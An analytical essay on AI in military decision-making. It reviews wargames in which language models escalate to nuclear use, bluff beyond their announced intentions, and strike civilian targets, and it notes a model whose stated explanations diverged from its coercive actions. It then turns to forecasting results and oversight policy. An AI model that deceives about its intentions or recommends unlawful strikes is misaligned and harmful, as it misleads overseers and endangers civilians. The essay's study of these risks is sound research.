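Dear also predicts that comparisons with software will make leaders spell out the mental models behind their decisions. This would help even if AI never made a strategic decision. A president who had written down how much worse it is to bomb an innocent country than to spare a guilty one would find it harder to change that figure later to justify what she already wanted to do.

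According to a 2019 review from NDU Press, Payne concluded in a 2018 book that machines would make key decisions in war without human thought. He was more cautious in *I, Warbot* (2021), predicting "incredible combatants, but limited strategists". He thus rejects Hunter and Bowen's pessimism about tactics but shares much of their doubt about strategy.

*I, Warbot* uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory creativity searches a known set of possibilities, combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas, and transformational creativity changes the limits of what is possible. In her review, Salisbury says that machines excel at exploration, only appear to combine ideas and cannot achieve transformation. Her evidence is that a chess program would be useless at Go. That evidence is outdated, because one language model can now write software, summarise intelligence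 and attempt puzzles that its developers never showed it. It is hard to say whether any of that counts as transformational, since the term has no agreed test.

In the podcast, Payne listed strategic questions that he thought machines would struggle with, including what opponents are thinking, what they intend, how hard they would fight to keep what they have, and what one wants oneself. Of these, only the last calls for a judgement. The others call for predictions about opponents' minds. Such predictions are difficult, but a model that made them well would remove much of Payne's reason for thinking machines poor strategists.

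Payne expected people and machines to work together on strategy, like chess players who consult a computer before moving. He thought there had to be a "firebreak", a point at which people take over from algorithms, but said it was not clear where. A firebreak may be hard to maintain, because an algorithm's advice can influence the decisions people make. If a chatbot drafts the list of explanations for the explosion and leaves out a fire on board, the president may never consider that a fire caused it. Payne made a similar point about F-35 pilots, who pull the trigger themselves but rely on information that machine learning has already processed.

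### "Cannot" and "should not"

Johnson says that machines cannot reliably assist human commanders, let alone replace them. He also says that automating command is a bad idea, partly because it could shift moral responsibility onto technology. These claims need different kinds of support. If a model's explanations of a long series of incidents at sea were more accurate than those of naval staffs, that would be evidence against the first claim, but it would not settle whether a government should let the model start a war.

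The argument that AI should not exercise strategic judgement rests mainly on responsibility and consent. An officer who gives a bad order may face a court martial, and a president may lose an election, but nobody can meaningfully punish software. Payne told the Carnegie Council that society, through its elected representatives, has to decide how much to entrust to autonomous systems. On that view, a parliament could sensibly forbid a machine to decide whether to go to war, even if the machine had predicted every past crisis correctly. It could also let a machine advise on such decisions while accepting that the machine cannot take responsibility for them.

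Policies based on what AI cannot do may not last long. In 2023 a government could have justified human command by saying that AI was unable to reason about unfamiliar situations. By late 2026 that argument had become weak, though the government could still argue that strategic aims are disputed, that AI's answers to strategic questions cannot be checked, and that someone must be accountable.

The abstract arguments also leave out how AI systems behave when they face strategic choices. *AI Arms and Influence* points out that earlier studies, including Payne's own, had to theorise without data on real AI systems' decisions. Experiments can test whether a model correctly predicts an opponent's reaction, or escalates when a person would hold back.

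## How AI models perform in wargames and forecasting

Researchers test how AI models make strategic choices mainly through wargames, in which language models play the leaders of states in an imaginary crisis. These games attract more attention than forecasting tests because the models often use nuclear weapons in them. In forecasting tests, researchers ask models to predict real events whose outcome nobody knows yet. The results are easier to interpret than those of wargames, since researchers can eventually check the predictions against what happened.

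### Simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, across seven scenarios, such as a race for mineral deposits or a dispute that nervous allies were watching. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, valued at −95, to all-out nuclear war, valued at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values.

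Nuclear use on the battlefield occurred in 95% of the games. That figure appears to include every move from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards, and two of the higher levels involve only threats against cities, so the true share may be a little lower. The first three columns of figures below show the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear use | Threat against cities | All-out nuclear war | Forecasts within 50 points of opponent's move |
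|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war but reached it by accident in two games. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the simulation gave each nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three rungs more severe. This rule turned GPT-5.2's final warning in one game and its battlefield strikes in the other into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

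No model chose any of the ladder's eight options for making concessions, which included a purely symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action the models took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did.

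The models also bluffed. Claude usually did what it said it would when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it mostly went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt. In 2022, an AI system that combined a language model with strategic planning had already reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, so they can hide their plans and break promises. This weakens the objection that AI wins only when both sides can see the whole board, but Diplomacy still has fixed rules and an agreed winner.

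The last column of the table is the most direct evidence of whether AI can predict an opponent's intentions, which Payne had expected to be difficult for machines. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, but some of the worst errors came at critical moments. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won. All the opponents were AI models, so these results don't show how well a model would predict a human leader.

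### Rules and goals that reward escalation

The scoring in *AI Arms and Influence* favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was larger. A big enough lead in territory ended the game. A model that made a concession was therefore likely to lose territory, even if the same concession would have been sensible in a real crisis.

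Another rule gave the models a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first. Until one side had done so, a threat against cities, valued at 850, counted as only 350 when territory was calculated. After the first nuclear use, it counted in full. The scenario texts added to this incentive. In one, the players read that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and in another that backing down would cause a cascade of allied defections.

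In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in a similar crisis. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking them from a menu. In the first version, they avoided war but made some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, but without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

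League and Dawson suggest that the goals of a game may drive escalation more than any tendency in the models themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, suggested that models learn to escalate from their training data, because scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they concede that they cannot tell these explanations apart. They also cannot say whether the missing goals or the free-form moves account for the difference from Payne's results. An experiment that varied the goal and the menu of moves separately, with many runs of each combination, could show which of the two accounts for it.

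If League and Dawson are right, much of the fault lies with the person who writes the instructions. Telling Red to settle the dispute on its own terms gives the model a value for victory (*B* in the firing rule) but leaves it to estimate how bad a nuclear war would be (*C*). A real government could make the same mistake when it asks a model for a plan.

### Nuclear policy questions

The largest test so far used single decisions instead of whole games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation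 scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

These figures are much lower than the 95% in Payne's study partly because they count decisions instead of games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players together. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, about 47% of games that long would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). A small rate per decision can therefore become a large one over a long crisis in which a system repeatedly advises a leader. Payne's rules probably explain some of the remaining difference, though the two studies also used different models.

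The answers also changed from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% of them a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. The first figure is consistent with fairly stable answers, since a model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Jensen and colleagues also ran the models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers. The second figure is more worrying, because a model might advise a president to threaten a nuclear strike but give non-nuclear advice if she asked again a minute later. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would reduce this problem, but that answer could still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

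The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added pressure. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may reflect actual policies rather than bias. For example, a model may recommend a nuclear threat to Pakistan because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

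The answer options also affected the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. All 14 responses proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had not allowed. A model's apparent rejection of arms control may therefore result only from the limited choice of answers.

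An earlier CSIS test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), covered escalation, cooperation, alliances and intervention. It has 400 expert-written scenarios, according to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the other models. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, the rate of nuclear options was lowest for the United States, so a model's apparent leniency towards a country can depend on the kind of force in question.

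The most recent test, an informal one, suggests that current models still respond to country names. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians and that destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi struck most of the time whatever the victims' nationality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the victims were Iranian, 21 when they were from a fictional country, and none when they were American. Zero strikes in 32 runs means Claude's true strike rate for American victims is probably below about 9%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

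Swapping the roles gave the same pattern. As the United States, Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but as China it never struck the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The evidence is a blog post about one invented dilemma, but the effect is large, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the test. An army that tested one model and then bought another from the same company could badly misjudge how the second would behave.

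The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice, though it should have no bearing on whether to launch a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall measured whether AI models chose to strike civilian targets. Such a choice is closer to an error by an accepted standard, because the law of war forbids deliberately attacking civilians and civilian buildings, whatever the attacker hopes to gain. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, set in the South China Sea, eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, it picked three actions per country from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian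 targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces, and attacking them can be lawful. The models did not differ significantly in their strikes on these targets, but LLaMA made significantly more strikes on civilian targets than Gemini. The region made no significant difference. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose during the simulations, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall estimated these deaths from a few historical attacks of each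 kind, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions per simulation. Even LLaMA's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of its actions, compared with about 17% (42 strikes per simulation) if actions were chosen at random. The models therefore showed a strong tendency to avoid hospitals and refugee camps, but they did not fully comply with a rule that allows no exceptions. Drinkall notes that half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that he had no human players for comparison. He also tested general-purpose models without the extra training or filters that a military version might have.

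### Older experiments and newer models

The study by Rivera and colleagues started much of this research. They had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, run countries in a simulated world, while another model described the consequences of each action. All five escalated, though peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones. The models built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 follow-up found similar results in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1.

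*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended partly on whether the experimenters had them simulate a discussion among the players or only state the team's decision. Telling a model about the players' backgrounds and preferences did not make it act accordingly.

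Like these older models, newer ones are sensitive to how experimenters set up the game, but the evidence no longer shows that models generally escalate. Newer models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game under Payne's rules, avoided war in two of League and Dawson's three versions, and almost never chose nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision. A model's reputation from one game also does not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons most often in Payne's games, but the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute among allies over Greenland. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the United States in that study, sometimes offered dialogue while choosing coercive actions, so someone who read only a model's explanation could misjudge what it was doing.

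### Two exercises at the US Army War College

Models are more likely to advise military staffs than to command countries. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. In a wargame about the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan and got one that looked sound but required resources the team didn't have. The players noticed the problem half an hour into the game. One of them still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay", and the team nearly lost because of the delay.

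In the other exercise, student army strategists had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy they eventually proposed. The students never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude, as Hunter and Bowen do, that systems like Donovan cannot perform abductive reasoning.

The case is too weak to support that conclusion. The students also overlooked Taiwan, which doesn't show that they are incapable of abduction. GPT-4o's training data must have contained a great deal about Taiwan, so it would probably have mentioned Taiwan if simply asked what else China might want. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and neither exercise had a comparison team without AI. GPT-4o was also more than a year old at the time. The resource mistake is better evidence of a weakness,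 because the plan broke a constraint that anyone could check.

### Why escalation is not always a mistake

A wargame can show that a model chose a nuclear threat, but not that the threat was wrong, because leaders who accept the same prediction can still value the outcomes differently. Suppose a model estimates that a threat has a 90% chance of making the other side back down and a 10% chance of starting a war. If a leader values the other side backing down at 10, war at −100 and giving in at −5, the threat is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, on average, so it is better than giving in. For a leader who values war at −200, the threat is worth −11, so giving in is better.

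Restraint can also fail. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most cautious player, and its opponents exploited that to take its territory. If the United States always gave in to threats, other countries would presumably make more of them. A model that never escalated would be much less dangerous than one that always did, but it would be an equally poor strategist.

Expert opinion can't settle which answers are correct either. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, America's most senior officers recommended a large air attack on Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and negotiation. Kennedy's choice would have counted as wrong on a benchmark that scored answers by agreement with those officers. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison partly because experts disagree so much that it would have required answers from a wide range of people.

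Human wargames are also an imperfect standard because people, like models, behave oddly in games, where no lives are at stake. League and Dawson say that games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders don't have. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, recalls a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear conflict received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They relied on it even though they had been told its effects were uncertain, and those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it.

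Models may also be poor substitutes for the people they imitate. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are. The models Lamparth tested did not reflect players' backgrounds, which supports Cohen's argument, at least for models from 2024. A game that uses AI players to predict what a particular foreign leader would do therefore deserves little trust.

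Having a model also decide what happens after each move adds another risk. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what counts as having happened. If the model describes a minor naval incident as a massacre, players may escalate even if each is behaving sensibly. Payne avoided this by calculating results with fixed formulas, but his formulas rewarded the higher rung on the escalation ladder.

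For these reasons Matlin thinks wargames are useful as stress tests but cannot prove a model safe. This seems right, because a model that recommends a strike on a hospital in one run out of thirty has a real fault even if the scenario is flawed, while a model that never does so has only been shown not to do it in that scenario. Wargames can also reveal when a model changes its answer for bad reasons, such as a reworded sentence or the order of the options. Experimenters can find all these faults without agreeing on the best strategy.

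### Forecasts of real events

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

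Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting programs. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). They use a different measure, in which zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
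| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The AI team had almost caught up by 2026, and the gap that summer was so small that it could easily have arisen by chance. As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI program. The programs also varied greatly in quality, and a team made up of all 274 scored −12.08.

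In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had argued that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that most of the leading AI forecasters are specialised systems and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind.

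Tests on past events are less trustworthy than the recent tournaments because the outcomes may be in the model's training data. Telling a model to ignore outcomes it has seen does not work well, according to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026). The tournaments largely avoid this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Small samples also weaken older results. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that a group of 12 models matched a human crowd in 2024, but on only 31 questions.

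These results are the best evidence against the claim that AI cannot make the predictions needed for strategy. A staff that wants the probability of an election result or a ceasefire by March should now consult an AI forecaster as readily as a human expert. But the tournaments cover many subjects, so matching humans overall doesn't guarantee matching them on wars and crises. The tournaments also rely mostly on public information, while the most important facts in a crisis are often secret. And a government that knew its enemy used a particular forecaster could plant false reports to distort the forecasts.

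The president whose destroyer exploded in the strait also needs to know how likely the other side is to close the strait if she bombs its naval base, and how likely if she waits. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. They are hard to score even afterwards, because she can choose only one option and nobody will observe what would have followed the other. A model's record on ordinary questions is therefore only indirect evidence of how accurate it will be on the forecasts that matter most to her decision.

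## What defence analysts propose

Most defence analysts want armed forces to keep using AI, and they propose ways to catch its errors earlier or make them less harmful. Each remedy applies to one step between data and action, so it stops some errors and misses others. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context for using decision-support software. It also recommends that operators take exams, that units renew their certification regularly, and that an officer in each unit record what goes wrong.

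### Keeping target records current

The Minab strike began with an outdated label. An expiry date on every target record would be the simplest way to stop such labels from staying in use for years. If a database holds 20,000 records and each takes half an hour to recheck, rechecking them all every two years would take 5,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about three analysts. If 1% of buildings change use each year, as in the earlier example, about 2% of labels would be wrong by the time their records expired, compared with 18% of labels left alone for twenty years.

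The drawback would be greater if a war began when many records had lapsed, because commanders would then have to spare real targets or override the rule, and they might well override it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) refers to reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the account in which the analyst's 2019 note never reached them. If commanders did bypass a warning, a date on the screen would not have been enough. The software would have had to block the target until a named officer gave a reason for trusting the old information. It is unclear whether Central Command's new procedures include this requirement.

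Expiry dates don't filter out data that is recent but wrong. CSET points out that enemy deception and sensor placement distort what commanders know. It adds that traditional intelligence work can be more valuable than AI where combat data is scarce.

### Testing in realistic conditions

Kuntz argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* (2025) that the Pentagon cannot yet predict how accurate its AI will be in war. Some programmes have excellent measures, but she sees no sign of department-wide measures that could inform a decision in a command centre. She wants selected senior commanders and the Pentagon's AI office to spend a few years developing rival sets of analytical tools, after which the defence secretary would choose the most useful. This would duplicate work, but two groups working separately may notice mistakes that one would miss.

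Two Senate bills propose more specific tests. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require trials in operational settings with a realistic civilian presence, according to Just Security. Of the testing proposals, this one most directly addresses the base-rate problem, because a test range with few civilian vehicles makes a system's flags look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary road. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow exceptions to its limits on autonomous weapons only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. Either requirement could be expensive, since showing that failures are rare takes thousands of trials.

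Testing can also continue after a system enters service. CSET wants units to share performance figures with data scientists, which could reveal a problem that begins only when the weather or the enemy's camouflage changes. Suppose a unit checks 200 randomly chosen labels each week and normally finds that 2%, or four, are wrong. An alarm set at nine or more errors would go off falsely about once a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alarm would detect the change in the first week about two times in three. This works only if the unit can find out which labels were wrong. An analyst can look again at a photograph of a lorry, but it is hard to establish afterwards whether a man killed in a strike was a fighter.

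### Showing uncertainty and sources

A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a second team reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. If that group contains 60 of the errors and the team catches half of them, it removes 30. If the team reviewed 200 nominations at random and still caught half the errors, it would remove only about 10.

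This works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because only their order matters. But wrong nominations must score lower than right ones. An old database entry that the software scores as certain would never reach the second team.

Showing sources would have helped more with the false report about the Chinese ship, because readers could have seen that the identification came from a chatbot. But links to sources take time to read, and many people who receive an intelligence report aren't cleared to see the intercepts behind it.

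A list of sources also doesn't explain how software weighed them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, raises this problem in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Military planners now ask AI which targets to attack and with what. A human planning staff includes people with different expertise who check one another, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how AI arrived at a plan.

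### Limits on where and how long a system may act

Commanders can restrict a system's autonomy to reduce the damage from errors that no test has found. The weapons in the earlier example made 12 wrong attacks in two hours. If they had to stop after every ten attacks until someone confirmed the results, the first ten would include an average of 0.5 wrong attacks. If a shared flaw made every attack wrong, the weapons would hit ten wrong targets before the first check, instead of 240 in two hours.

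The drawback is that the weapons might stop in the middle of a battle. An enemy who learned the limit could send ten cheap decoys first. Geographic limits have a similar weakness, because the enemy can move just outside the permitted area. However, geographic limits let commanders choose places that few civilians use.

CSET recommends adjusting software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. A threshold that suits empty sea should change when the fleet approaches a fishing port. This requires someone to notice the change in conditions in time to adjust the settings.

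None of the Senate bills that Just Security reviewed deals with the overall pace of attacks. The American and Israeli campaign in Iran struck 17,000 targets in 40 days, or about 425 a day. A daily cap on attacks tied to the number of qualified reviewers would protect the time available for each check, but Just Security expects the US military to resist limits on pace.

### Training operators and recording mistakes

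CSET proposes mandatory exams for anyone who operates decision-support software in lethal operations. It also proposes that each unit have a "responsible AI officer", modelled on the officers who run safety programmes, who would report mishaps to a higher authority. If one brigade discovered that its software mistook haystacks for vehicles, other brigades could be warned before they made the same error.

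The evidence that training reduces automation bias is weak. The West Point experiment could not show why the cadets did better, and the Patriot crews' training made them trust the machine more. An exam on which buttons to press would therefore do little good. A more useful exam would include wrong recommendations and measure how many of them the operator caught and how many correct recommendations the operator rejected.

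Long-term use of AI may also erode the skills that reviewers need. Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton want the Pentagon to study where AI improves or degrades human performance.

Training cannot give reviewers time or independent evidence. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The experiments on human review support this warning, particularly where reviewers see a label but not the evidence for it.

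### Confining AI to bounded staff work

Some errors arise because people ask software for things it cannot reliably provide. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel, from predictions about how people will interact. It argues that the second kind lacks accurate models and directly observed data, and that no system can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do. It also warns that flexible software without a defined purpose invites misuse.

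One response is to give AI only staff tasks whose answers someone can check, such as translating documents, scheduling transport or testing whether a plan exceeds the available fuel. Software that checked fuel requirements might have caught the unworkable plan that Donovan produced at the Army War College. The main drawback is that staff would lose useful forecasts. Given AI's recent forecasting record, allowing only physical predictions would now be too strict. A better rule would allow a forecast if the system had a good record on similar questions, and require staff to treat anything else as a suggestion.

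Payne's firebreak is also hard to maintain. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, published by Marine Corps University, proposes using AI in the planning process so that a force can act first, while avoiding overreliance. But a machine that drafts the options also influences which one a human chooses.

### US policy and Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons that have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The word "appropriate" allows less human involvement in a ship's defensive gun than in a drone that searches roads, but it gives outsiders no clear way to tell when a commander has delegated too much. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,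 the Pentagon says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but Horowitz has pointed out that the directive does not require this.

The directive covers only weapons, so it leaves out software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly assume it leaves human judgement intact. CSIS's proposed change would cover such software only if it can act without further human approval. A House proposal would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, even when a person approves every strike, as in the use of Maven. Neither of the wartime errors in Iran involved an autonomous weapon, so the House proposal is better aimed at the failures that have occurred.

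On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required annual reviews after that. It also called for standard testing methods and a training curriculum. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a new version shortened testing. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

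Other policies emphasise speed. In January 2026 Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The group that oversees the Pentagon's autonomous systems started in 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group in 2027.

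*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports, citing a Government Accountability Office audit, that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed and that nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished. If this is accurate, even good rules about testing and incident reports may have little effect.

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, though the memo says the defense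 secretary can delegate existing powers if no law is passed. A single headquarters could collect failure reports from every service and correct a shared flaw once for all of them. But the mission described in the memo stresses fast, cheap production and combat power, and does not mention testing.

Congress may add requirements through the annual defence bill. Just Security reports that the Senate version would require realistic testing, a central record of failures, and training in how to question or override AI. The House version has its own incident-reporting programme. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and the final votes are usually in December or January.

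### Chinese and NATO policy

China's armed forces have a policy of "intelligentization", which means adopting AI throughout the military. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a Harvard study group, says the policy became an official part of military modernisation in 2020. Chinese researchers have since used the DeepSeek language model to generate military simulations. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* describes a 2026 threat assessment which says that China is quickly deploying autonomous drones and building swarms into its doctrine.

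China told the United Nations in 2022 that military AI should remain safe and under control, but when the Harvard group wrote, China had not adopted formal principles like those of the United States or Britain. The White House says America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Too little is publicly known about how Chinese officers review targets to confirm this for China.

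NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Several correspond to remedies above; traceability, for example, would favour showing officers the sources behind a report. But the principles set no error rate or review time, so two allies could follow them and still choose very different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act doesn't fill this gap because it excludes systems made only for military use. The Dutch government launched an international commission, GC REAIM, which published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

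### The case for faster adoption

Kuntz asks how a defender with few forces already in place could stop an invasion from about 100 miles away, roughly the distance from mainland China to Taiwan. She proposes a network that finds the attackers, assigns a weapon to each and fires, possibly without waiting for human approval. Ships moving at 20 knots would make the crossing in a little over four hours. If 20 reviewers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and spent ten minutes on each, they would need more than eight hours.

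This argument is strong for a defender facing a sudden attack, particularly at sea, where most objects in the invasion force would be military, but much weaker for a country that chooses when the war starts. The United States and Israel began the war with Iran, so American planners could have spent another day checking the list that contained the Minab school. Kuntz's support also depends on tools that can predict the network's accuracy, which she says the Pentagon lacks.

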